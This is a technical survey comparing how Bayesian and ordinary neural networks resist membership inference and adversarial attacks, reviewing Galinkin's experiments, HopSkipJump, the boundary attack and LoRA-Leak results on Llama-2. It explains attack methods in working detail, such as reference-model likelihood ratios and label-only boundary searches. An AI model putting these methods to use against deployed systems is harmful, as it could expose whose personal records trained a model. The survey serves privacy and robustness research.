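# Membership inference and adversarial attacks on text models, Bayesian and non-Bayesian

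## The two attacks and what makes a model Bayesian

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as one patient's hospital notes, was in a machine-learning model's training data. This is a threat to the people whose data trained the model. In an adversarial attack, the attacker changes an input slightly, within set limits, so that the model gives a wrong answer, which can harm anyone who relies on its output. Researchers developed both attacks largely on image classifiers and later applied them to models that read text.

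Both attacks depend on a model's outputs, which depend in part on how the model predicts from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An ordinary neural network uses one fixed set of weights, while a Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over weights and averages the predictions that different weights give. People mostly use Bayesian networks to get more reliable confidence estimates on unfamiliar inputs. It is much less clear whether they are also easier or harder to attack.

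### Membership inference as a game

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defined membership inference as an experiment, and *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) restated it as a game. A challenger draws a training set from a population of records and trains a model on it. The challenger then tosses a coin to choose either a record from the training set (a member) or a record from the population that is not in the training set (a non-member). The attacker receives the record with its correct label, may query the model and draw further records from the population, and has to guess whether the record is a member. Yeom and colleagues score the attacker by the true-positive rate (the share of members correctly called members) minus the false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly called members).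 Blind guessing scores 0 and a perfect attacker scores 1.

Membership inference can work because training lowers the model's loss on the training records. The loss on a record is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the loss falls below some threshold. Yeom and colleagues showed that overfitting, a gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data, is enough to let an attacker do better than chance. They also showed that overfitting isn't necessary, by building a training procedure that hardly overfits and still reveals membership.

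Carlini and colleagues argue that counting an attack's correct guesses is the wrong way to rate it, and they give a convincing example. Suppose attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given user. Both attacks are right 50.05% of the time, but attack B is practically useless, while attack A exposes one user in a thousand.

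Something similar happened when they ran the loss attack on a real model. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The attack was right about 60% of the time overall. It was right every time when it labelled the 1% of pictures with the highest loss as non-members. But it was right only 48% of the time when it labelled the 1% with the lowest loss as members, although these should be the most likely members. The attack couldn't reliably identify members because an easy picture has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

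Many papers instead report the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, with 0.5 as chance. The AUC summarises the attack over all thresholds, including those with false-positive rates above 50%, which are useless. Carlini and colleagues found that these rates supply more than half of the loss attack's AUC. Attack A exposes one user in a thousand with certainty, but its AUC is barely above 0.5. An AUC near 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a model is safe from membership inference.

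False positives matter even more when members are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidate records are members. An attack that catches 30% of the members and wrongly flags 10% of the rest finds 300 members and flags 9,900 non-members, so only about 3% of the records it flags are members. An attack that catches only 5% of the members but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest finds 50 members and flags 99 non-members, so about a third of the records it flags are members. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) similarly argues that good average discrimination is not enough for auditors, who use these attacks to check models for leaks, if most of the positive findings have no support.

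This is why researchers report the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate. At 1%, it is the share of members that the attack identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members. Carlini and colleagues prefer 0.1% or lower, and at 0.1% the loss attack identifies no members. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes true-positive rates at low false-positive rates as the usual kind of metric for models of sequences such as text, too. The AUC is still used, partly because it is a single number and easy to plot.

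### Reference models

The loss attack applies one threshold to every record, although some records are harder to learn than others. A stronger attacker works out what loss to expect on the particular record in question. To do so, the attacker trains a set of reference models (also called shadow models), which copy the target's design and training procedure, on random subsets of similar data. Some of those subsets contain the record and some don't. In the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, the attacker collects the record's loss from every reference model, fits one bell curve to the losses of models that trained on the record and another to the losses of models that did not, and computes

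$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

where $\ell$ is the target model's loss on the record. A large ratio points to membership.

An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose the target model has a loss of 1.1 on both a hard record and an easy one, and all the bell curves have a standard deviation of 0.3. On the hard record, reference models average a loss of 1.0 if they trained on it and 1.6 if they didn't, so the ratio is about 3.8 to 1 in favour of membership. On the easy record, the averages are 0.4 and 0.9, so the ratio is about 12 to 1 against membership.

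The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that no other test on the same evidence catches more members at a given false-positive rate. This holds only as far as the bell curves fit the losses, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* warns that the test may fall short of optimal when the losses follow another distribution. The larger obstacle is the compute needed to train reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) say in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that this attack needs tens or hundreds of them, while some rival attacks need one or two. For a large language model, training even one often takes too much compute.

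### Adversarial examples as optimisation

An adversarial example is a solution, usually an approximate one, to a constrained optimisation problem. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that first described the phenomenon in deep networks, poses it as a search for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that makes a classifier $f$ output a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

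The last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values in its legal range. Later work more often fixes the size of the change beforehand and looks for the most damage within that budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y$ for the correct label, $L$ for the loss and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of changes that the attacker may make. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ is commonly the set of changes that move no pixel by more than some small $\varepsilon$.

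The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows which way to push each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use it to take a single step of the full permitted size, the gradient-sign step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that these small changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the step shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, they changed how a large image network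 classified a photograph. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on handwritten digits, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, they raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

One large step is crude, since the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and corrects after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

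The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses. They therefore conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better, which is a large part of why projected gradient descent became a standard test of robustness. The conjecture concerns gradient attacks on images, so it does not guarantee robustness against every attacker.

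### A distribution over weights

Bayesian inference starts with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights $w$ before any data come in, and updates it on the training data $\mathcal{D}$ by Bayes' rule. The result is the posterior:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)$$

To predict a label $y$ for an input $x$, the model averages over the posterior. The exact average is an integral that nobody can compute for a neural network, so in practice one draws $M$ weight settings and averages those:

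$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_i)$$

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) treats an ordinary model as the limiting case of a Bayesian one, with all the probability on one setting of the weights. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) points out that standard training with a penalty on large weights already searches for a peak of a posterior. A Bayesian model and an ordinary one can therefore share their data, architecture and prior, and differ only in whether they predict from the peak or from the whole distribution.

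Some classifiers are called Bayesian even though they have no distribution over their parameters. A naive Bayes spam filter, for example, uses Bayes' rule to turn the frequencies of words in spam and in ordinary mail into a probability that a message is spam. But its frequencies are fixed numbers, so this report treats it as non-Bayesian. It would be Bayesian if it kept a distribution over those frequencies and averaged its predictions over it.

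The exact posterior can't be computed in practice, so the results depend on how it is approximated. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples of the weights by simulating a particle that moves over the surface of the posterior, and given enough time its samples follow the true posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran it on image classifiers and a classifier of film reviews. They needed 512 specialised processors, and one sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, often an independent bell curve for each weight, and searches for the member closest to the posterior.

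The Laplace approximation takes even less computation. It puts a bell curve around the weights found by ordinary training, with a width set by how sharply the loss curves there. Daxberger and colleagues stress that one can add it to a finished network without retraining. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) presents Monte Carlo dropout, which makes a prediction by running the same input through the network several times, switching off random units each time, and averaging the results.

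These methods do not all give the same result. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, explain that common variational methods and Monte Carlo dropout concentrate around one solution, while the true posterior of a large network has many. Deep ensembles average the predictions of several ordinary networks trained from different random starts. Their inventors presented them as a non-Bayesian method, but others have since interpreted them as an approximation to the Bayesian average. Izmailov and colleagues found that the predictions of ensembles were closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than the predictions of standard variational inference were. A result about attacks on "Bayesian models" is therefore primarily a result about one approximation, and it may not hold for others.

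### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

With several weight samples in hand, one can separate two reasons for an uncertain prediction. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, illustrate data uncertainty with a coin: however many tosses a model has trained on, the best forecast of the next one is still 50–50. Model uncertainty is different. It arises where the training data leave the weights poorly determined, and more data can reduce it. The usual measure is entropy, $H[p] = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest for an even spread:

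$$\underbrace{H\left[\tfrac{1}{M}\textstyle\sum_i p_i\right]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{M}\textstyle\sum_i H[p_i]}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{model}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the prediction from the $i$-th weight sample, and $I$, the mutual information between the label and the weights, measures how much the samples disagree. Suppose there are two classes, and one weight sample gives the first class a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Each sample is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.325, and the remaining 0.368 is model uncertainty. If both samples had given 0.5, as for the coin, the total would again be 0.693, but all of it would be data uncertainty. The averaged prediction is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the individual samples.

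An ordinary model has one set of weights, so there are no samples to compare. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) applies the same split to a text classifier, and its baseline with one set of weights has zero model uncertainty by construction, even when its predictions are wrong.

Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between data uncertainty and model uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the choice of model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects that researchers use the two terms in different ways. Smith and Gal note that model uncertainty can never exceed total entropy. An attacker who pushes the averaged prediction towards a confident wrong answer therefore also pushes model uncertainty down.

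Both attacks need little change to work on a Bayesian model. The membership attacker uses averaged probabilities instead of a single model's. For adversarial examples, Feng and colleagues recommend taking the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction, so that the attack targets the model's actual output.

In a direct comparison on images, Galinkin (2021), *Who's Afraid of Thomas Bayes?*, found that Bayesian classifiers leaked more than ordinary ones about which examples were in their training data, and were about as easy to fool. Galinkin left text for later work, and it is unclear whether either result holds there. An attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts but can't do the same to tokens, the units of text from a fixed vocabulary that a language model reads. Large language models also have far too many weights for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so a Bayesian version may well treat only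 a small part of the model as uncertain, as Bayesian LoRA does with a compact update learned in fine-tuning.

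## The view that Bayesian models leak more and resist no better

Galinkin argued that the better confidence estimates of Bayesian networks make their training data less private. If a model's confidence tracks how familiar an input is, anyone who can read the confidence learns something about the training data. On this account, a Bayesian model is much more confident about a record it trained on than about one it has never seen, and membership attackers look for that gap. A few months earlier, in *The Influence of Dropout on Membership Inference in Differentially Private Models*, Galinkin (2021) had directly compared uncertainty estimates, which are meant to show the user in advance whether an input is familiar, with membership inference, which is meant to recover the same fact afterwards. Galinkin concluded that sensitive applications probably can't have both good uncertainty estimates and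 private training data.

The argument has a gap. The case for Bayesian networks is mostly that they lose confidence on inputs from a different distribution, such as a photograph of a cat shown to a classifier of handwritten digits, but a non-member in the membership game comes from the same population as the members, so it is another digit. Suppose an ordinary model gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on members and 0.98 on non-members, and its Bayesian counterpart gives 0.95 and 0.85. Then the Bayesian model leaks more. But averaging could also turn 0.99 and 0.85 into 0.90 and 0.83, and then the Bayesian model would leak less. Only an experiment can show which happens.

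### Galinkin's experiment

Galinkin trained two kinds of image classifier: LeNet-5, a small early network with five hidden layers, and ResNet-18, a deeper one with shortcut connections that make it easier to train. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For each classifier and dataset, Galinkin trained an ordinary version without dropout and a Bayesian version with Monte Carlo dropout, making eight networks in all. Galinkin stopped training early to limit overfitting and tuned no settings, to keep the two versions as alike as possible.

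The membership attack follows a method from Salem and colleagues' *ML-Leaks* (2018) that needs only one reference model. The attacker builds a synthetic dataset that resembles the target model's training data, trains the reference model on part of it, and collects the reference model's class probabilities for records it was and wasn't trained on. The attacker then trains a small classifier to tell these two sets of outputs apart and applies it to the target model's outputs.

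To test resistance to adversarial attacks, Galinkin used Microsoft's Counterfit toolkit to run the boundary attack and HopSkipJump, and counted how often each succeeded. Each cell below gives the ordinary network's figure first and the Bayesian network's second.

| Data and network | Test accuracy | Membership attack accuracy | HopSkipJump success | Boundary attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
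| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 98.48% → 98.01% | 63.91% → 64.72% | 58% → 52% | 52% → 50% |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 98.66% → 98.02% | 62.49% → 73.38% | 64% → 66% | 70% → 62% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 58.43% → 58.56% | 58.86% → 66.85% | 94% → 85% | 92% → 87% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 75.40% → 73.20% | 72.10% → 77.16% | 69% → 60% | 71% → 57% |

### How much more the Bayesian networks leaked

The membership attack was more accurate against the Bayesian version in all four pairs, averaging 69.05% versus 63.2% on MNIST and 72.01% versus 65.48% on CIFAR-10. Galinkin summarises this as Bayesian models being about 10% more vulnerable, but that is a ratio of accuracies, and the difference is about six percentage points. If the result holds, the 10% figure understates the added vulnerability, because blind guessing already gets half the answers right. If members and non-members are equally common, the true-positive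 rate minus the false-positive rate rises from 0.26 to 0.38 on MNIST and from 0.31 to 0.44 on CIFAR-10, an increase of more than 40%.

The gap also varies widely around the averages. On MNIST it is 0.8 points for LeNet-5 and 10.9 points for ResNet-18, and the two CIFAR-10 gaps are 8.0 and 5.1 points. The MNIST finding therefore depends almost entirely on one network. Galinkin noticed that the attack worked about equally well against the other three MNIST networks, and suspected that their predictions were too noisy to separate them.

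Galinkin reports no repeated training runs, so the table can't show how much a gap would change if both networks started from different random weights. The earlier paper gives a rough idea, because it includes a similar comparison for LeNet-5. In that paper, dropout raised the attack's accuracy from 58.82% to 64.60% on MNIST and from 54.76% to 60.16% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST gap was 5.8 points in the earlier paper and 0.8 in the later one. The attack's accuracy on the ordinary MNIST network differed by five points between the papers, nearly as much as the average effect under study. The two set-ups may have differed in their details, so chance may not explain all of the difference, but the size of any single gap is not very reliable.

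The direction of the effect deserves more weight. The earlier paper also covers networks trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. Dropout raised the attack's accuracy on those networks too, from 53.57% to 60.01% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.74% to 58.62% on MNIST. That makes eight comparisons with the same sign across the two papers, although one author ran all of them with one kind of attack.

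The MNIST figures are puzzling for another reason. The ordinary networks got more than 98% of the test digits right, so they can't have overfitted much. Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks*, attacked a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, and their better attack was right only about 55% of the time. Galinkin's was right 63% of the time on the easier digits. The synthetic data may explain the difference. In the earlier paper, Galinkin made it by randomly resizing, cropping, flipping and rescaling the original images. If the non-members in the final test were also altered copies, the attack could succeed partly by telling altered digits from clean ones, since a Bayesian network should be less confident on strange inputs such as a mirrored 7. Neither paper makes clear which records the final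 accuracies come from. If they do include altered copies, part of the measured leak is the drop in confidence that a Bayesian network is meant to show on unusual inputs.

Even without that problem, the results could not show the risk to any individual record, because Galinkin reports accuracy and AUC but not true-positive rates at low false-positive rates. The attack also uses only class probabilities, so the results don't show how much a model would leak if its uncertainty scores were released too.

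### Dropout in training and dropout in prediction

The ordinary networks had no dropout, whereas the Bayesian network uses it in both training and prediction, so the two versions differ in two respects. Most people use dropout only in training. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) explains that ordinary dropout forces the network to learn without relying on any one group of weights, and that the finished model then uses all its weights and gives the same answer every time. Used this way, dropout guards against overfitting and does not average over a posterior.

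Dropout in training and dropout at prediction may well push leakage in opposite directions. *ML-Leaks* proposes ordinary dropout as a defence against membership inference and reports that higher dropout rates lowered the attack's performance. In repeated runs, Kaya and colleagues found that dropout cut the attacker's advantage by about 40%, less than several other methods did. If dropout in training had the same effect on Galinkin's networks, it should have reduced their leakage, and the random passes at prediction must have increased it by more. The true effect of Bayesian averaging would then be larger than the measured gap, which would strengthen Galinkin's claim.

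That inference is shaky. Bayesian dropout applies to every layer, often at a high rate, and may change training in ways that the lighter dropout in other studies doesn't. Galinkin gives neither the dropout rate nor the number of passes behind each prediction in the main comparison. A single pass would add noise without averaging it out. Testing a third version of each network, with dropout in training but not in prediction, would have separated dropout's effect on training from its effect on prediction.

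The best independent support for the direction of Galinkin's result comes from deep ensembles, which avoid this confound because every network trains in the ordinary way. *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (Rezaei, Shafiq and Liu, 2021) compared single networks with ensembles of up to ten. Where averaging improved accuracy, attacks that use the model's confidence generally improved too. For one class of CIFAR-10 images, the divergence between members' and non-members' confidences (0 means identical distributions) rose from 0.23 for a single network to 0.30 for the ensemble.

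Rezaei and colleagues attribute this to agreement among the networks. Nearly all the networks classify a training image correctly, while fewer classify a new image correctly. Suppose all ten networks give a member's correct label a probability of 0.95, while for a non-member seven give the correct label 0.95 and three give it 0.05. For seven of the ten networks, an attacker who sees only that network's output can't tell the two images apart. The ensemble averages the ten outputs, so it always gives the member 0.95 and the non-member 0.68. When the researchers compared only images that the same number of networks got right, the difference in average confidence between members and non-members almost vanished, except on the few images that most of the networks got wrong.

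This is a better argument than the one from familiarity, because it concerns non-members from the same population as the members. It also implies that the effect should be small on MNIST, where the networks in an ensemble rarely disagree, and Rezaei and colleagues found that averaging barely changed either accuracy or leakage there. Yet Galinkin's largest gap is on MNIST. The agreement effect probably did not produce that gap, which makes it the least trustworthy of the four. Monte Carlo dropout should also show a weaker agreement effect than an ensemble, since its samples stay close to one solution and disagree less. The result also depends on the attack. When Rezaei and colleagues instead altered each image slightly many times and counted how often the label changed, they often found ensembles harder to attack than single networks, because an ensemble's labels are more stable.

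### Two attacks that see only the label

Galinkin's two adversarial attacks need neither gradients nor probabilities. The attacker submits an image, sees the returned label, and tries again, which is a realistic model of an attack on a commercial service.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the boundary attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Unlike gradient attacks, it starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original photograph. Each step combines a small random move sideways with a small move towards the original. The attacker keeps the new image if the model still mislabels it, and otherwise discards it and draws another. The image moves along the boundary between wrong and right labels and gets steadily closer to the original.

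Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, realised that the rejected moves contain useful information. Their attacker first finds the boundary by binary search, repeatedly halving the stretch between a misclassified image and the original. From the point $x_t$ on the boundary, the attacker tries $B$ small random moves and computes

$$\widetilde{\nabla S}(x_t) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

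where $u_b$ is a random direction, $\delta$ is a small step size, and $\phi$ is 1 if the model misclassifies the moved image and −1 if it doesn't. Directions that lead to errors count positively and the others negatively, so the average points roughly straight into the region of wrong labels. The attacker takes a step that way and begins again with a new binary search. Against one CIFAR-10 network, Chen and colleagues reached a median distance of 0.56 from the original after 1,000 queries, while the boundary attack was still at 2.78.

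Both attacks start with a misclassified image and try to reduce its distance from the original, so a success rate is meaningful only with a limit on that distance. Brendel and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting median distances. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if the change stayed below a stated threshold within a stated number of queries. Galinkin gives a success rate but no distance limit, so readers can't tell from the 52% for LeNet-5 on MNIST how visible the changes were. The networks can still be compared if the limit was the same for all of them.

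### Whether the Bayesian networks resisted better

In Galinkin's reading, using a Bayesian network made no difference to how well adversarial attacks worked. Galinkin finds this reasonable because the two versions should have similar decision boundaries and the attacks use no information about a network's internals. The dataset mattered far more, with HopSkipJump succeeding 77% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 60% on MNIST. Galinkin suggests that larger colour images contain more features that help prediction but are easily disrupted.

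But in the table, the attacks succeeded less often against the Bayesian network in seven of the eight comparisons. Their average success rate was about 65%, compared with 71% for the ordinary networks. This gap of about six points is as large as the membership inference gap, which Galinkin calls very clear.

Sampling error accounts for some of the differences in attack success. Galinkin reports 100 iterations for each attack on each network, which probably means 100 attempts. The difference between two success rates near 70%, each from 100 attempts, has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a gap must reach roughly 13 points to be distinguishable from chance. Rates close to 100% vary less. Only two of the eight gaps pass this test, and only barely: HopSkipJump on LeNet-5 and the boundary attack on ResNet-18, both on CIFAR-10. With eight comparisons, one or two marginal results are weak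 evidence of a real difference.

Pooling the attempts gives a stronger signal, with a gap of 6.4 points and a standard error of about 2.2. But that calculation wrongly treats the attempts as independent, when both attacks hit the same networks and perhaps the same images. Counting pairs of networks is safer. Averaged over the two attacks, the Bayesian network did better in all four pairs, but if Bayesian averaging made no difference, all four pairs would still favor the same type of network one time in eight. The membership result has the same four-out-of-four pattern. Its accuracies are probably more precise because they rest on many more records, but it too depends on a single training run per network. It is hard to see why one of these results should count as clear and the other as nothing.

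The apparent resistance may come from randomness disrupting the attack rather than from a more robust model. A network that drops random units at prediction time can give different labels for the same image, and attacks that rely on every label being correct may fail. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) shows that a little randomness can badly weaken attacks that see only labels, which Brendel and colleagues had hoped would cope with it better than attacks that read probabilities. When an MNIST classifier's answer was replaced with a random other label 5% of the time, HopSkipJump's median distance from the original image rose from 0.61 to 2.16, and the boundary attack's from 0.46 to 15.58. Querying three times and taking the majority label restored most of HopSkipJump's performance but did not help the boundary attack. A single wrong label can send a binary search to the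 wrong place, and it can presumably also move the boundary attack's random walk to the correctly classified side.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then built an attack for noisy labels. It estimates how unreliable the labels are near the boundary and makes as many queries as that noise requires. With 5% random labels, it reached a distance of 0.63, almost the same as without noise, using about 25% more queries. It also worked on networks with dropout at prediction time, where it found adversarial examples about as close to the original as HopSkipJump found on the same network without dropout. Heavy noise could raise the number of queries by orders of magnitude, so randomness slows down an attacker who pays per query, but it gave almost no protection against one willing to make enough queries.

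This may partly explain Galinkin's numbers. If random labels had badly disrupted the attacks, the boundary attack should have weakened far more than HopSkipJump, as it did in the experiment with 5% noise. In Galinkin's table, the boundary attack lost 7.3 points on average against the Bayesian networks and HopSkipJump lost 5.5, a small difference. Dropout noise also differs from random labels because it mostly flips answers close to the boundary, and averaging over many passes would remove most of it. The figures are consistent with mild interference from noise, a small real gain in robustness, or luck. An attack adapted to noise would have helped distinguish these explanations. Later researchers have tested Bayesian networks with stronger attacks that use gradients.

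### Why Galinkin expected text to matter more

Galinkin saw text as the natural next step and thought privacy was a more pressing concern there than for images in most applications. Carlini and colleagues had already extracted passages of training data from a language model, which is a stronger leak than revealing that a record was in the training data. On adversarial inputs, Galinkin noted that the space of possible changes is more complex for text, and that new attacks on text classifiers alter characters in ways a reader can't see. The earlier paper had also suggested trying transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

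The membership attack needs only a vector of class probabilities, so it would run on a text classifier almost unchanged. The agreement effect could appear wherever sampled networks disagree more about new documents than about training documents. But the boundary attack and HopSkipJump would have to be rebuilt for text, because their binary search needs a point halfway between two inputs, and no such point exists between two sentences.

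## The view that Bayesian models hide their training data better

There is also a reasonable case that Bayesian models hide their training data better. A membership attacker exploits the traces that single records leave on a model, and a Bayesian model relies less on any one explanation of its training data. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) argues that overconfidence helps the attacker, and averaging over weights usually makes a model less confident. The case rests on reduced overfitting, dropout as a defence, and a theorem about drawing weights from a posterior.

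### Less overfitting

Yeom and colleagues worked out exactly how much overfitting gives away to a very simple attacker. Suppose the loss $\ell$ never exceeds some number $B$. The attacker looks at the model's loss on a record and answers "non-member" with probability $\ell/B$. The attacker's advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is then

$$\text{Adv} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid \text{non-member}] - \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid \text{member}]}{B}$$

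The numerator is the gap between test loss and training loss. If the loss just counts errors, $B$ is 1 and the advantage equals training accuracy minus test accuracy. If a classifier gets 100% of its training records right and 73% of new ones, this attacker has an advantage of 0.27 without using any reference models. Anything that narrows the gap reduces the advantage in proportion.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Membership Privacy in Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, tested whether Bayesian training narrows the gap between training and test accuracy. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to every step of ordinary gradient training, which keeps the weights moving around the posterior instead of settling at a peak. On 1,000 credit applications, 400 of them used for training, the ordinary network classified all the training records and 73.4%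 of the test records correctly. The SGLD network classified 81.1% and 73.6% correctly, and the AUC of a loss-threshold attack fell from 0.677 to 0.536. On about 40,000 patches of breast-tissue images, the AUC fell only from 0.669 to 0.641, and the accuracy gap from 17.0 points to 15.6.

Averaging gave almost none of this protection. When Wu and colleagues averaged the predictions of three SGLD models, the attack's AUC was 0.536 on the credit data, the same as for one model, and 0.643 on the images. This is a weak test of averaging, because the three models came from the last three training steps and their weights were probably close to identical. The result still suggests that the noise during training gave the protection, and that a model with one fixed set of weights can have it too.

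A deeper problem with using the gap to measure leakage is that averaging can shrink the gap while making the attack easier. In the invented ensemble from earlier, all ten networks give a member's correct label a probability of 0.95, while for a non-member seven networks give 0.95 and three give 0.05. A single network's average loss is 0.05 on members and 0.93 on non-members, so the gap is 0.88. Averaging the networks' predictions gives the non-member's correct label a probability of 0.68, for a loss of 0.39. The gap drops to 0.33, which makes the ensemble much safer by the formula above.

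If the attacker answers "member" whenever the correct label gets a probability above 0.9, the attack on a single network catches all the members but wrongly flags 70% of the non-members. Against the ensemble, the same rule catches all the members and flags no non-members, so the attacker's advantage rises from 0.3 to 1. Averaging reduces the loss most on records where the networks disagree, and those are mostly non-members. A smaller loss gap between members and non-members is therefore nearly guaranteed, and is weak evidence that the ensemble hides its training data better.

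This may be why Bayesian training reduced leakage on the credit data, while dropout-based Bayesian image classifiers leaked more in Galinkin's 2021 comparison. Wu and colleagues' ordinary credit network had memorised its training set completely, so noise had a lot of overfitting to remove. Galinkin's ordinary digit classifiers can't have overfitted much, so Bayesian training had little to fix. Similarly, Rezaei and colleagues found that an ensemble of networks stopped after 5 passes through the data leaked less than a single network trained for 81, though the ensemble was slightly less accurate.

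If that is right, Bayesian training should hide members when it replaces training that overfits heavily, and averaging networks should expose members when each network already fits its training records but the networks disagree on other records. A clean test would compare one posterior draw with the average of many independent draws from the same posterior. Wu and colleagues came closest, but they used three draws that were hardly independent.

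Reducing overfitting also does little to protect the people most at risk. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that models which generalise well still expose particular training records, namely outliers, noisy records and records that are inherently hard to classify. In medical data, an outlier may well be a patient with a rare condition. Of the defences the paper compared, regularisation and dropout gave the best balance of privacy, accuracy and computation.

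### Dropout as a defence

*ML-Leaks* made an early case for dropout as a defence against membership inference. The test was fair because the attacker knew about the defence and trained the reference model with dropout too. On a set of shopping records with 100 classes, switching off half the connections in the input and hidden layers cut the attack's precision (the share of flagged records that were members) from 0.89 to 0.64 and its recall (the share of members found) from 0.86 to 0.63. Dropout also made the classifier more accurate on more than half the datasets. The one target it hardly helped was a text model, a classifier of newsgroup posts.

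In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested the defence on modern language models. LoRA fine-tuning freezes a pre-trained model's weight matrix $W$ and learns two thin matrices with few entries, $A$ and $B$, so that the layer uses $W + AB$. For the dropout tests, they fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on 10,000 news articles, 10,000 chatbot conversations or 8,000 medical exam questions. They made three passes through each dataset, few enough to avoid serious overfitting, then attacked 512 members and 512 non-members from each dataset.

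Their strongest attacks use the public pre-trained model as a ready-made reference model. The attacker measures how much a text's score, such as its loss, changes between the pre-trained and fine-tuned models. A large improvement suggests that the text was in the fine-tuning data. The table gives the best AUC among these attacks, with the gap between validation and training loss in brackets.

| Dropout rate | News articles | Conversations | Medical questions |
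|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 (0.059) | 0.724 (0.009) | 0.779 (0.024) |
| 0.65 | 0.724 (0.046) | 0.693 (0.001) | 0.759 (0.020) |
| 0.85 | 0.686 (0.033) | 0.663 (−0.007) | 0.736 (0.016) |
| 0.95 | 0.610 (0.014) | 0.611 (−0.018) | 0.691 (0.009) |
| 0.99 | 0.553 (−0.003) | 0.543 (−0.030) | 0.602 (−0.006) |

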